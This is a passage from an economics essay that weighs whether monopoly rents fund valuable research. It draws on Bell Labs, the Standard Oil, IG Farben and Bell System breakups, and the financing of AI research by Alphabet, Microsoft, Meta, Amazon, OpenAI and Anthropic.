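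### Bell's research after 1956

Bell Labs grew despite the decree, from a staff of 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Bell built on its own earlier patents slightly less often, but other companies built on them more, and their increase was more than three times as large as Bell's decrease. Bell also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could now enter, so some work in other fields may have been lost.

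This is good evidence against the third premise, that enforcement destroys more research than it adds, but Bell was an easy case. It kept its monopoly and its regulated return, and it could still charge for new patents. Royalties had never been an important source of income, and a company spokesman said losing them would not significantly affect future revenue. By contrast, a drug company that had to give away its patents would lose most of the reward for its research.

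The Bell monopoly paid for research that smaller companies could not have afforded. But much of the benefit outside the telephone business came after antitrust pressure led Bell to share the results, and leaving the company alone would have given up that benefit.

### The rise and decline of corporate laboratories

Other large American companies had outstanding laboratories in the mid-twentieth century. In the 1960s, DuPont's central laboratory published more articles in the main American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

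The early history of these laboratories gives the second premise some support. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that in the 1920s and 1930s large companies in concentrated industries were especially likely to invest in research. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), which cites the same paper, companies in concentrated industries published 3.5 times as much research as those in competitive ones. But companies invested most in the sciences where American universities were behind, and Arora and colleagues concluded that the companies were making up for this weakness. Federal funding for university research later grew about twentyfold, from $420 million in the mid-1930s to $8.5 billion in 1985 (in 1982 dollars). The early record therefore does not show that monopoly is needed for research where public funding is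 plentiful.

In their 2019 paper, Arora and colleagues argue that antitrust enforcement encouraged corporate research. When the authorities made it hard to grow by buying other companies, large firms had to develop new products themselves. DuPont, for example, expanded its fundamental research in the late 1940s, after the success of nylon and a series of Justice Department investigations. When enforcement relaxed in the 1980s, acquisitions became easier and companies had less need for their own laboratories.

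Research's share of American companies' research and development spending then fell from about 30% in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Lack of money was not the reason at General Electric. Its sales rose from about $25 billion in 1980 to $100 billion in 1998, while the number of people with doctorates in its corporate laboratory fell from 1,649 to 475 over roughly the same period.

Some of the other causes favour the argument from research. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015. It found that companies did more research when they used the results in their own inventions, and less when rivals used them. In the 1970s, for example, Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built the first personal computer with a graphical interface. Apple and Microsoft profited from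 much of the laboratory's work, while Xerox itself profited mainly from the laser printer, which was close to its copier business. A company with fewer rivals loses less of the benefit of its research to them.

The claim about acquisitions is harder to test, because it rests mostly on timing and on company histories such as DuPont's. During the same decades, universities became a better source of inventions, Congress strengthened patent protection and investors pressed companies to sell unrelated businesses. Any of these could have led companies to close laboratories even if merger control had stayed strict.

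## Who pays for AI research today

AT&T's customers paid for Bell Labs through their telephone bills. Today Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for AI research out of older businesses such as advertising, office software and online retail. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with them but have no such business, so their finances help show whether this research needs profits from market power.

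### Research spending and data-centre construction

Most headlines about AI spending concern capital spending, money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion in total. Research is a separate and much smaller expense, though people sometimes cite sums like this as if they were research budgets. The table's figures come from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft (2026) and Meta (2026), except the figure for Amazon, which comes from Fitzgerald.

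| Company and period | Revenue | Research expense | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | $61 billion (15% of revenue) | $91 billion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $332 billion | $36 billion (11%) | $116 billion |
| Meta, first half of 2026 | $117 billion | $39 billion (34%) | $51 billion |
| Amazon, 2026 (planned) | – | No separate figure | $220 billion |

Amazon's accounts combine research with the cost of running its computing infrastructure, so they contain no comparable figure. The gap between Alphabet's research and capital spending is growing. The company plans capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure, while its research expense would reach about $76 billion if it grew as fast as it did in 2025.

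Capital spending and research expense also overlap, so adding them together counts some costs twice. Microsoft counts the cost of training AI models as research, along with the depreciation of equipment its researchers use. Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. If Microsoft bought $60 million of servers for its researchers and used them for six years, $60 million would appear in capital spending at the start and $10 million a year in research expense.

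Some of the research expense has little to do with AI or even research. Alphabet's 2025 figure includes most of a $2.1 billion pay charge at Waymo, its self-driving car company, and Microsoft's includes write-downs in its Xbox games business.

The nearest thing to a published budget for a hyperscaler's central AI research is "Alphabet-level activities", a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mainly of shared AI research and excludes AI work within particular products. These activities cost $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024, and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier, according to Alphabet (2026). Alphabet spent almost three times as much in 2025, $45.4 billion, on buying back its own shares, so it could have lost a great deal of profit that year before it had to cut its central AI research.

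That cushion has since shrunk. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell by 70% to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Alphabet's was negative in the third quarter, partly because it paid a European fine. Meta's was also negative, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it bought back none and borrowed $24.9 billion. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) describes a general move towards debt and share sales to pay for AI infrastructure.

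A loss of rent would therefore hurt more now than in 2025. The companies could protect research by building fewer data centres, but that would not be easy either. By the end of September, Alphabet had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

### Which rents pay for it

Alphabet and Meta fund AI research mainly from advertising. Google's advertising brought in 73% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, and the division that includes it made an operating profit of $139 billion, ten times as much as Google Cloud. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. The high cloud profits that the CMA found at Amazon and Microsoft are therefore weak evidence of who pays for research at Alphabet and Meta. In 2024, a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, which is the source of some of its advertising profit.

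Google's cloud business provided 27% of Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 12% a year earlier. It earned $11.1 billion of the $40.6 billion total, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Lower cloud prices would have done little harm to Google's research budget in 2025, but they could do more harm in future.

Rents can also pay for research that turns out to have little value. Meta's Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and similar devices, lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $0.8 billion. Advertising profits have let Meta fund the division for years. Reality Labs may yet succeed, but a company that had to persuade outside investors every year would probably have stopped sooner.

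### DeepMind and the transformer

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and covered its heavy losses for years while the laboratory had almost nothing to sell to the public. During that time DeepMind worked on problems such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Its AlphaFold system largely solved that problem, and biologists can now look up about 200 million predicted shapes for free. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work.

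DeepMind is the best recent example supporting the second premise, because few investors would have waited so long. But it had raised money from private investors before Google bought it, so Google was not its only possible source of funds. The purchase also removed a potential independent rival.

The transformer is better known but a weaker example. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), written by eight researchers working at Google, described this design for neural networks. It lets a model compare all the words in a passage with each other at once instead of reading them in order, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later. All eight researchers eventually left Google, several to found AI companies, although one returned in 2024.

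Google paid for the work out of its profits, but much of the benefit went to its competitors and their customers, so the work was worth far more to the public than to Google. This spillover also gave Google a reason to publish less in future, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that companies do less research when rivals use the results.

But the transformer did not need a monopolist's budget. The team at Google trained its best model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which many universities could have afforded. The team also built on attention, a method that academic researchers had published in 2014. Google's main contribution was to pay researchers well and leave them free to try things, which a well-funded university could also do easily.

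### Developers without an older business

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is a third more than Alphabet spent on all its research in 2025. Revenue has also grown quickly. Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July.

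Anthropic and OpenAI have both relied on hyperscalers for funding. By early 2025, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, which together made up most of what Anthropic had raised. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer from 2019. When OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, Amazon had promised $50 billion of it, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia accounted for 73% of the total.

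In these years, AI research depended on rents less directly than before. Profits from retail, software, advertising and chips paid for research at OpenAI and Anthropic through investments, whereas Google had paid for DeepMind by buying it. Barnett regards such partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which the large platforms supply money and computing power and developers supply the inventions. Developers also spend much of the money on renting computing power from the platforms.

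The platforms have gained overall, on paper, from their investments. Microsoft (2026) reports a gain of $3.2 billion on its stake in Anthropic in a single quarter, and gains of about $5 billion after tax on OpenAI over the year to June. Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 from its stakes in companies including Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, then lost $8.7 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). These figures are changes in the stakes' value, so they do not measure how much money reached the developers. But they suggest that an investor without a monopoly could have had the same motive to invest.

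Other investors might have been too cautious in 2019, when OpenAI had no significant product. By 2026 they clearly were not, since Anthropic's share offering raised about seven times what Amazon and Google had committed to the company by early 2025. The second premise is therefore more plausible for the early, uncertain years of AI research than for the present.

One drawback of relying on public investors for funds is that they can change their minds. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026), although by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. A company with steady rents can keep a laboratory going through a stock market slump, while one that depends on selling shares may have to cut back.

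Anthropic's new shareholders are also hoping for rents. The first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. To give shareholders 10% a year on that value without any further rise in the share price, Anthropic would have to earn about $175 billion a year, which would be hard if competition kept its prices close to its costs. This is Schumpeter's argument again, and it does not justify protecting existing profits. If the authorities convinced investors that no AI developer would ever earn high profits, research would probably suffer. A case against Google's advertising business or Microsoft's licensing terms would not have that effect, and might make newer companies more attractive to investors.

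### How much of the research reaches the public

The second premise holds only if the research is valuable to the public, which depends partly on whether other people can use it. Google published the transformer in full. In March 2023, however, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. More recently, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on how AI was speeding up its research.

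Secret research still benefits the public, but less than published research does. Customers get better or cheaper models even when the methods are unpublished, and rivals have usually caught up within months. But scientists outside the companies cannot check or build on methods they have never seen, and several developers may spend money discovering the same thing.

Companies have also hired many people who might otherwise have done public research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. If a company hires a professor who would have published similar work at a university, its research budget overstates what it adds to research. The professor may achieve more with the company's computing power, but only that extra achievement supports the second premise.

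*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that companies worked on a narrower range of subjects than universities and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing. Those methods have since been very successful, so the companies may have chosen well. Still, a company that owns data centres has less reason than a university to look for methods that would make those data centres unnecessary.

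Mathematics is the clearest recent case of companies giving away valuable results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

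In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In December, Google DeepMind said it had proven one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

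Anyone can read these proofs and build on them, but outsiders cannot use the internal models that found them. DeepMind's work fits the second premise well because Alphabet's profits pay for the laboratory. OpenAI's work shows that a company can do research of this quality without a dominant older business, although much of its money came from companies that have one.

### How these firms differ from Bell Labs

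Regulators limited AT&T's profits, but nobody limits Alphabet's or Microsoft's, so their shareholders would keep any money saved by cutting research. High profits let these companies afford research but don't oblige them to fund it.

After 1956, AT&T also had to license its patents. Today's companies have no general duty to share their AI research, and a duty modelled on the 1956 decree might achieve less than the decree did. A patent describes an invention publicly, so a court can order its owner to let others use it. AI developers rely more on keeping their methods secret, so a court would also have to order them to explain those methods. Even the transistor licences worked partly because Bell held a course on how to make the device.

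Bell's scientists could spend decades on a subject with no obvious use in telephones, and DeepMind had something close to this freedom in its early years. Such freedom is harder to provide when a developer typically stays among the leaders for only a few months, because a project that produces results in 2040 won't help it keep its customers next year. Alphabet can still afford such projects more easily than Anthropic can because it has a profitable older business.

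AT&T had almost no competitors in telephone service, while the AI companies compete hard with each other. This competition makes them quicker to turn research into products. An AI developer that was as slow to release a new method as Bell was with its silicon transistors would soon lose customers. Competition also makes the companies more secretive, since a published method helps rivals immediately. The openness of Bell Labs owed a lot to regulation and antitrust pressure, so letting today's companies keep their rents would not be enough to reproduce that openness.

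### Whether heavy investment is a sign of competition

Some defenders of the large firms think the firms' spending shows that they have no monopoly. John Tamny, the editor of RealClearMarkets, argues in *Gargantuan 'Big Tech' Investment Discredits 'Monopoly' Alarmism* that a secure monopolist would not need to invest so much and that its shareholders would not allow it. He points out that few people outside the industry had heard of OpenAI or Nvidia a little over three years earlier.

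Barnett gives this view more historical support. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple's iPhone and phones running Google's Android made them insignificant. Microsoft Office lost so many users to Google's free alternatives that by 2022 the two had nearly equal shares.

These companies do feel threatened. Google probably would not have changed its search engine so quickly if chatbots had not offered another way to find information. But a threatened monopolist may invest to remain a monopolist. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist outspends a newcomer because it has more to lose. Very large investments can also discourage others from entering, since a new cloud provider would have to compete with a company that plans to spend $220 billion in one year.

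Amazon expects its AI spending to strengthen its older cloud business too. Fitzgerald quotes the company as seeing "a strong linkage between AI spend and growth" in its core services, because customers who buy AI also buy more ordinary storage and processing. This could mean that Amazon offers a good product, or equally that customers who come for AI become harder for other cloud companies to win.

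Prices and profits are better evidence than the amount a company invests. Alphabet's operating profit was 32% of revenue in both 2024 and 2025, while the price advertisers paid per click on Google's search and related services rose by 7%. Meta's operating margin fell from 43% to 31% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, even though the average price of an advertisement rose by 12%. Its research expense rose by two-thirds.

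Higher ad prices do not prove that Google or Meta has market power, since they may partly reflect more effective advertisements. But they give no sign that competition in AI has yet forced either company to charge advertisers less. A company can face strong competition in AI and still earn rents in the older business that funds its AI work.

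## What breakups did to research: Standard Oil, IG Farben and the Bell System

The third premise of the argument from research is that enforcement would destroy more research than new rivals would add. Breakups are the most severe test of this premise because they divide a company instead of changing how it behaves, but there have been few. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes the 1984 division of AT&T as the only breakup of a monopolist under Section 2 of the Sherman Act in a century, and studies it alongside the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil. *Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (Poege, 2022) examines a German chemical company that the Allies divided after the Second World War.

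A vertical breakup separates businesses at different stages of supply, such as a pipeline company and the refineries that depend on it. This removes the pipeline owner's reason to favour its own refineries. A horizontal breakup splits one company into several that do the same kind of work. This creates competitors immediately, but it may also divide a research team or duplicate its work.

| Breakup | Type | What it separated | Patents afterwards |
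|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1911 | Vertical | Oil transport from refining and production | Up 14.9% in oil-related fields |
| IG Farben, 1952 | Horizontal | Three large chemical companies and about a dozen smaller ones | Up 77% for a 200-point fall in HHI |
| Bell System, 1984 | Vertical | Local telephone lines from equipment and long-distance calls | Up 19.0% in telecommunications |

### The case against Bell

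In the early 1970s the Bell System still had over 85% of local telephone service in the United States, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the market for telephone equipment. Its local lines gave it power over the other two markets. Nobody would buy a telephone that Bell refused to connect, and a rival long-distance company needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers.

The Justice Department sued in 1974 and made three charges:

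- Bell had kept competing long-distance companies from connecting to its local networks.
- It had refused to connect equipment that its own manufacturer, Western Electric, had not made.
- Its local companies had bought most of their equipment from Western Electric.

Regulation may have encouraged this behaviour. Regulators held down the price of local calls, so Bell could not fully exploit its local monopoly by charging more for them. It could earn more by using the local lines to win business in less regulated markets. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, believed that regulation created this kind of incentive, and he resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle.

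In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. On 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells". AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. Some of the Labs' staff moved to Bellcore, a new research company that the Baby Bells owned jointly. The Baby Bells had to give all long-distance companies equal access to their lines and were not allowed to manufacture equipment.

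The 1956 decree had opened Bell's patents but left Western Electric with its captive customers. The breakup let those customers buy elsewhere, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

### Invention after the Bell breakup

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured invention by counting patents. They treated a technical field as part of telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They then compared the telecommunications fields with closely related ones in which Bell had been less active. Patenting followed almost the same path in both groups from 1970 until the settlement, then grew faster in telecommunications.

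Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed 19.0% more telecommunications patents a year than the comparison predicts, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0% to 31.1%. That is 14.2 extra patents a year in each of 75 areas of technology, or 1,065 a year in total. About 63% of the increase came from companies and inventors that already had patents, most of them in the same area of technology, so capable rivals were ready to enter the market when Bell lost control of it.

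Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect on Bell's own research by comparing Bell with a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%) that had matched Bell's patenting before the breakup. Afterward, Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a loss equal to 24% of what Bell had filed before. The net gain of 1,065 patents already includes this loss.

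The size of Bell's decline is uncertain. A related method put it at 196 patents a year. The government also dropped a separate antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have encouraged IBM to invent more and made Bell's decline look larger by comparison.

The number of Bell patents among the most cited 10% in their field and year, the usual measure of importance, rose by about 16 a year, or 37%. But when Watzinger and Schnitzer judged patents by how the company's share price moved on their publication, the number of top patents fell by at least 22 a year. Both results could be right, because an invention earns less for a company that has competitors, even if it is just as useful to everyone else.

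Invention also became more varied. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7.0%, or by 8.9% excluding Bell's own patents. Inventors cited Bell's earlier work less often, which suggests they were trying approaches Bell had not. Before the breakup, a single company's managers decided which of many good ideas to develop. For example, Bell Labs built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it feared people would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

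In an article for *ProMarket*, Schnitzer and Watzinger add that Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although Bell had developed much of the technology. Bell shares the blame for that delay with federal regulators, who had to allocate the radio frequencies.

### Whether the patents reflect real invention

Companies may patent more without inventing more. The new patent appeals court made patents more attractive from 1982, and companies with new rivals also had more need to protect their ideas. The court affected the comparison fields too, so it probably explains little of the difference. Among 78 companies outside the Bell System, research and development spending as a share of sales also rose by 1.6 percentage points more in telecommunications than in related industries, an increase of 28%.

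Two other legal changes affected telecommunications more directly. The US Supreme Court began to allow some software patents in 1981, and new rules for data services took effect in 1980. Leaving out software and data patents reduces the estimated increase only to 16.1%.

It is harder to rule out that engineers moved from the comparison fields into telecommunications. If so, the breakup redirected some research without adding to the total, and the country gained fewer than 1,065 patents a year. The breakup also came with conduct rules such as equal access, so the study cannot separate the effect of new ownership from that of the rules. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that regulators had tried conduct rules for decades while Bell owned the local lines, with less success.

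Some of the gains went abroad. If foreign inventors are included, Americans were responsible for 49% of the increase in US telecommunications patents and Japanese inventors for 41%. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion ten years later. American telephone customers may have benefited from the imports, but a government that wants its own companies to lead would see the deficit as a drawback.

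### Standard Oil and IG Farben

Standard Oil's control of pipelines and its exclusionary contracts with railways let it keep competing refiners and oil producers from moving their oil. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order dividing it into 34 companies. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patents in oil-related fields then rose by 14.9% relative to similar fields (confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

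This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Bell. Early patent records often lack the owner's name, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil-related fields by looking for the word "oil" in patents from 1931 to 1940. A field that had grown quickly since 1911 was more likely to contain such a patent, which could exaggerate the breakup's effect. Demand for petrol was also rising at the time as cars spread, and this would have encouraged research even without the breakup.

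IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world and received up to 16.5% of German inventors' chemical patents. It was deeply involved in Nazi war crimes and used slave labour at Auschwitz. To reduce its economic and political power, the Allies broke it up, mostly along the borders of their occupation zones. BASF grew out of the plants in the French zone, Bayer out of those in the British zone and Hoechst out of those in the American zone.

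These motives make the case useful to economists. Competition authorities may target industries where innovation is about to change anyway, but the Allies did not draw their zones with chemical research in mind. Poege used inventors' addresses to infer which successor would have owned each of IG Farben's pre-war patents, then calculated how much the breakup reduced concentration in each of 135 chemical fields. The calculation used the HHI, with shares of patents instead of sales. In the quarter of fields most affected, the index fell by about 1,200 points on average.

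Patenting grew faster after 1952 in the fields where concentration fell further. Splitting a company with 20% of a field's patents into equal halves lowers concentration by 200 points, and a fall of that size was associated with 77% more patents. The exact figure is doubtful because Poege's formula uses the logarithm of the change in concentration, so it also implies 28% more patents after a fall of only 10 points, which is hard to believe. A different measure, based only on how IG Farben's research was spread among its successors, gives an increase of about 20% for a typical difference between fields (one standard deviation).

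Companies with no connection to IG Farben produced most of the increase in patenting. The three main successors also patented more than before, and more than a comparison group of German electrical companies. The successors stayed in the same broad fields but increasingly worked on different things within them, so they did not simply repeat each other's research. The number of patents jumped at once while their average quality fell, which suggests that companies first became quicker to file, but quality recovered within a few years.

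The war makes the effect of the breakup harder to isolate, because bombing, the dismantling of factories and the loss of East Germany all affected the chemical industry. But the result changes little when Poege accounts for them. The timing also suggests that the breakup mattered, since the increase began after it in 1952, not when the patent office reopened in 1948.

Two features of IG Farben's breakup protected research. The company had at least 25 laboratories around Germany, so each large successor inherited working research teams. The Allies also gave all the successors free licences to IG Farben's patents, so none lost the right to use earlier inventions.

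### What became of Bell Labs

In a 2025 hearing on Google's advertising business, a Justice Department lawyer said AT&T's breakup had helped speed up the development of mobile phones. Judge Leonie Brinkema replied, "yeah, but we lost Bell Labs. That's what people comment on" (Feiner, 2025, *Breaking up (Google) is hard to do*, The Verge).

Patent counts cannot refute her point because they miss most basic science. For example, Bell's researchers discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which changed astronomy but could not be patented. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel prizes and three Turing awards, the highest honour in computer science. AT&T's research and development budget also grew, from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988. But many of the prizewinners had joined Bell under the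 monopoly, and a great laboratory can do excellent work for years after the conditions that created it have gone.

Those conditions changed after the breakup. AT&T could no longer add what MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs is dead long live Bell Labs* calls a "research tax" to every call, so research had to compete with other uses of the company's money. In *Inside Bell Labs*, Begley describes a shareholder who demanded to know why AT&T was paying a scientist to study ants in Brazil when it could have paid higher dividends, and says the company defended the work.

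In the late 1970s Bell Labs had 300 to 400 people doing research in the physical sciences, according to *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks* in Physics Today. The number later fell to about 110, then to about 60 within a few years, and by 2008 only a few were left. Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years there, told Physics Today in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008) that for his first 30 years the criterion was "Do good physics". After that, scientists were expected to look for ways to help the company.

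The timing suggests that the breakup was only one cause of Bell Labs' decline. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that about 1,500 scientists were still doing basic research there in September 1995, although the laboratory as a whole had shrunk considerably. AT&T was then dividing itself again, this time by choice, and most of Bell Labs went to a new equipment company, Lucent. Lucent's business shrank, and the total number of researchers fell by half after 1999, to about 600. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006.

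Companies that were never broken up made similar cuts. Arora and colleagues found that General Electric's corporate laboratory lost 71% of its staff with doctorates between about 1980 and 1998. Bell's physical-science staff fell by 63–73% from its late-1970s level, to about 110. The two figures count different kinds of staff, and Bell's may include scientists who moved to Bellcore, but they don't show Bell declining much faster. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* also names Xerox, IBM and Westinghouse among the companies whose long-term research faded in the 1980s. It lists changes in tax law, foreign competition and pressure from investors as causes alongside AT&T's breakup.

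*The decline of science in corporate R&D* found the same trend across many industries. Between 1980 and 2006, listed American companies participated less in scientific research, while large companies patented more. This makes the breakup look less important as a cause of Bell's decline. It also strengthens the objection to patent counts, because patents rose while basic science declined. The 19% increase in telecommunications patents is therefore compatible with a loss of science.

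The breakup probably contributed to that loss by making Bell Labs depend on companies that had to compete. A monopoly with a guaranteed return could have kept its physicists through Lucent's bad years. The public also lost published work that other scientists could build on. In the Physics Today article *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant*, Louis Lanzerotti, a physicist who had worked at Bell Labs, said that when companies publish less, other physicists don't know which problems are considered important.

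The breakup studies show that the third premise was wrong about ordinary industrial invention in the years after the Bell breakup, and probably after the other two. A defender of the old monopoly can still argue that one more discovery like the transistor would have been worth more than a thousand ordinary patents a year. The studies cannot refute this, because the Bell data end in 1990 and the value of such discoveries takes decades to become clear.

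### How far a hyperscaler resembles these companies

Schnitzer and Watzinger think the Bell case is a useful model when a company controls something essential to its rivals and uses it to exclude them, and when those rivals are ready to enter. AI fits the last condition well, because several model developers have the skills to use a new opening. Ordinary cloud computing has fewer such rivals, since even Google lost billions of dollars while catching up.

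The first condition fits less well. An American household in 1974 usually had one telephone line, and Bell owned it. An AI developer that Microsoft turns away can try Amazon, Google or a smaller provider. Existing cloud customers are harder for rivals to reach because they seldom switch, but that gives each large provider power only over its own customers.

Hyperscalers may also have less incentive than Bell did to exclude rivals. Bell could not freely raise its local prices, but a hyperscaler can profit from a rival AI developer by renting it computing power at a high price.

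Bell was also easier to divide because its local companies already had their own lines, staff and customers. At the Google hearing, the company's witnesses said that its advertising exchange relied on internal systems that a buyer would struggle to replace. They had an interest in making a sale sound difficult, but Brinkema gave weight to both the complexity and the lack of a committed buyer, according to Montoya (2026) in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. She ordered changes to the business in September 2026 without breaking it up, as ABC News reported in *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*.

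A breakup does not always need a buyer. The Allies gave IG Farben's shareholders shares in each successor, and Amazon could separate AWS in the same way. AWS is profitable enough to support itself, but an advertising exchange that depends on the rest of Google is a much less obvious candidate for a spin-off.

The type of breakup would matter a lot for AI research. IG Farben's chemists could keep working in the same laboratories after 1952. But if a court divided Google's AI laboratory into two competitors, each would have about half the computing power for training its next model, unless it could rent more. Separating the cloud business from the laboratory would do less damage, because the laboratory could rent computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

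Most of Bell Labs stayed with AT&T in 1984 but lost its connection to the local telephone monopoly that had helped pay for it. The closest equivalent today would be separating Google DeepMind from search advertising. Selling Google's advertising exchange, or even its cloud business, would leave DeepMind with its main source of money.

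## How control of chips, cloud and models can shut out rivals

Bell kept rivals out of long-distance calling through its control of local telephone lines. Economists call this foreclosure, which occurs when a firm that controls an input its rivals need refuses to supply them or supplies them on worse terms. A hyperscaler that rents computing power to an AI developer and also sells its own model could do the same to that developer. Foreclosure bears on the third premise of the argument from research, because a developer that cannot get computing power or reach customers has less money for research and less reason to do it.

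### Ability, incentive and effect

Authorities usually assess foreclosure by examining whether a firm is able to shut out rivals, whether it has an incentive to, and how doing so would affect competition. A firm has the ability if its rivals cannot easily get the input it supplies from anyone else. It has the incentive if the business it would win from them is worth more than the sales it would give up. The effect on competition may still be small if customers can turn to rivals that the firm does not supply.

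Suppose a cloud company earns $20 a year for each customer of a rival's AI model, which runs in its data centres, and $60 for each customer of its own model. If it cuts the rival off, it loses $20 for each of the rival's customers. If 40% of them switch to the cloud company's model, it gains an average of 0.4 × $60 = $24 for each of the rival's customers, so cutting the rival off is profitable. If only 30% switch, it gains $18 and ends up worse off. It breaks even if one-third (20/60) switch.

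This assumes the rival can't move to another cloud. If it can do so quickly, the company loses the $20 and wins hardly any customers.

The company can also partially foreclose the rival by slowing the rival's service. If 10 of the rival's 100 customers then leave, and 4 of those choose the company's model, the company gains $240 and loses $200. It still breaks even when one-third of the departing customers choose its model, but slowing a service is much harder to prove than cancelling a contract.

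Chicago-school economists and lawyers objected that a monopolist seldom needs to foreclose anyone, because it can charge more for the input instead. If the cloud company could earn $30 from each of the rival's customers instead of $20, cutting the rival off would be profitable only if more than half of them switched. Barnett thinks this objection is usually right, except when foreclosure forces a newcomer to enter two markets at once. In the 1990s, Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and restricted the main channels for distributing Netscape's competing browser. Netscape's browser might eventually have threatened Windows itself, so Microsoft had more at stake than browser sales.

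### What the FTC found in the AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, using its power to demand documents. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on documents up to September 2024 and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. The table gives the sums that the companies or the press had made public.

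| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore came back to the investors as cloud revenue. One cloud company noted that it risked little, because if its partner failed, it could resell the computing power or use it internally. The developers got discounts, sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use.

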